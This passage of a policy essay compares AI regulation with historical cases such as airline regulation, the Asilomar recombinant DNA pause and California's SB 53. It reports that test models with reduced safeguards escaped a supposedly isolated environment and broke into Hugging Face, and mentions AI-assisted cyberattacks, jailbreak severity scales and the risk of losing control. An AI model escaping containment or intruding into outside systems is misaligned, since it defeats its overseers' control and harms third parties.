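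Companies may lobby for different rules than they ask for in public. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had argued to European officials in 2022 that its general-purpose models should not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would produce weak rules, or none, and 15 of them mentioned companies' power to set the agenda. Seventeen interviews cannot show how much influence companies have, but they suggest that Stigler's theory, in which industries seek regulation, describes only part of what AI companies do.

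The events of June point to a different danger in licensing. In *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) argued that the United States already had a licensing regime but would not admit it. Later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could consult a published standard for what would count as safe enough. The June shutdown hit a market leader, so it did not entrench an established firm, but new firms have less money to survive a shutdown and fewer contacts in Washington. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that access restrictions can concentrate power. When officials approve a list of 100 organisations, everyone else has to compete or defend themselves with weaker tools.

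Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants a standard process for judging risks, with remedies in proportion to them. That would help if developers could not use the process against each other. Amazon, whose report prompted the June order, is a major investor in Anthropic and had little reason to hurt it. But another company with models to sell might report a jailbreak of a newcomer's model for commercial reasons.

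### The antitrust waiver

The airline comparison fits better when AI laboratories want to coordinate. The 1938 Act exempted agreements among airlines from antitrust law if the Board approved them. In the early 1970s the Board used this power to let American, United and TWA agree to cut flights on some coast-to-coast routes because too many seats were empty. The regulated fares stayed the same.

In 2026 Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI laboratories could discuss safety. Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). In November the US Chamber of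 Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The experts' answer fits the airline record. Companies can share a way of detecting hackers without restricting what they sell, and guidance could make that clear. An agreement to release models more slowly restricts output, as the flight cuts did, and would most benefit the firms already ahead. A slowdown could still be right because it might prevent a disaster, but these effects are a reason for the government, rather than the companies, to set its terms.

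### Size thresholds

Lawmakers have tried to exempt small developers from some AI rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must then assess risks, test the model against attacks and report serious incidents, and the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for those that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

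A small European company that crosses the computing threshold has the same main duties as Google, while in California it would have only the basic ones because its revenue is too low. But a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales can also train a very powerful model and stay below California's revenue threshold.

Computing power is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones. Over time, a fixed computing threshold also comes to cover ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, and to miss dangerous ones as developers learn to get more from each operation.

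### An Asilomar for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with AI risks, held a meeting at the Asilomar conference centre, where participants agreed on 23 principles for AI. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Thousands of people signed, including prominent researchers, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. By contrast, everyone seems to have complied with the 1974 call to pause some recombinant DNA experiments.

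The biologists had an easier task than AI companies. Their letter named two types of experiment, which few laboratories were ready to do, and most of the scientists depended on grants from NIH, which soon enforced the rules. AI companies answer to investors, who put $285.9 billion into private American AI firms in 2025, by Stanford University's count. Early biotechnology firms mostly followed Asilomar's rules voluntarily, but they had few products to sell and much to lose from frightened neighbours. An AI laboratory that paused its training in 2023 would have lost customers to its rivals within months.

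Some parts of Asilomar do carry over. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do, how many kinds of attack it helps, and how easy it is to use and to find. Like the four containment levels, the scale would match precautions to estimated danger. Asilomar's history suggests that insiders can do such technical work well but should not do it alone. Anthropic itself says regulation should eventually make such rules binding.

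Containment was the main idea of 1975, and at least one AI laboratory has already failed at it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had escaped an environment it thought was isolated and broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who switched off the safeguards and isolated the system badly. They add that rules on releasing models to the public miss such accidents. NIH's guidelines applied inside the laboratory, before there was any product, and AI rules could do the same.

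### SB 53 and the warning signs

Under SB 53, every developer of a model above the computing threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers above the revenue threshold must also publish a safety plan, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

| Warning sign | What SB 53 does | Present? |
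|---|---|---|
| Incumbents can object to new entrants | Nobody needs permission to release a model | No |
| Nobody has the job of measuring results | The state will report on incidents every year from 2027, but nobody has to measure costs or whether the plans reduce risk | Partly |
| Large fixed compliance cost at every size | The heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue | No |
| People can copy the controlled thing or go abroad for it | Californians can download models from foreign laboratories that the state can hardly reach | Yes |
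| A ban or funding cut leaves private activity unwatched | There is no ban, and the duties extend to internal use | No |
| The rule targets a method instead of a danger | Computing power decides who is covered, but the duties concern catastrophic risks | Partly |
| Fixed technical limit with no date for changing it | A state department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only legislators can change the number | Partly |
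| The regulated people are the main supporters | Anthropic endorsed the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it | Partly |

SB 53 lacks the two features with the strongest arguments against them, a right for rivals to object and a heavy cost for the smallest entrants. It clearly has one warning sign, but that sign mattered less for rules that supervise people than for rules that withhold a technology. Foreign laboratories make SB 53 a weaker protection against dangerous models in general, but Californians can still use it to learn what OpenAI and Anthropic are doing.

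SB 53 also lacks some protective features. It requires no outside audits or inspections, and companies write the plans they must follow. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a plan. If the law fails, it will therefore most likely fail as the voluntary nanomaterial schemes did, which harmed almost nobody but produced very little information. Unlike those schemes, SB 53 makes reporting a legal duty, which made a large difference in France, but the reports will be useful only if officials check them.

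### How large the danger is

The eight cases cannot show how dangerous AI is. Biologists in 1975 feared epidemics that never came, but that is not evidence about whether AI researchers are making the same mistake. In 2026, officials and critics disagreed widely about the danger. The director of the CIA compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, while EFF said that nothing about Mythos was dangerous enough to justify export controls.

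In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, and the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and they exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software. Britain's cybersecurity agency reported in March 2026 that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it. NIH's first revision of its guidelines, the fastest successful revision in the cases, took two and a half years, so a rule for AI may be out of date before its first scheduled review.

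The evidence is much thinner on the worst outcomes, such as people losing control of AI systems, yet the value of a rule can depend heavily on how likely they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs $1 billion a year in lost competition and delay, and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. If the chance was 1 percent, the rule prevents an expected loss of $1 billion a year, which equals its cost. At 5 percent the benefit is five times the cost, and at 0.1 percent it is a tenth of the cost. The airline, crop and privacy cases can help to estimate the cost, and the containment and licensing cases give a little evidence of how much a rule might reduce the risk. None of them helps to establish whether the chance is 5 percent or 0.1 percent.
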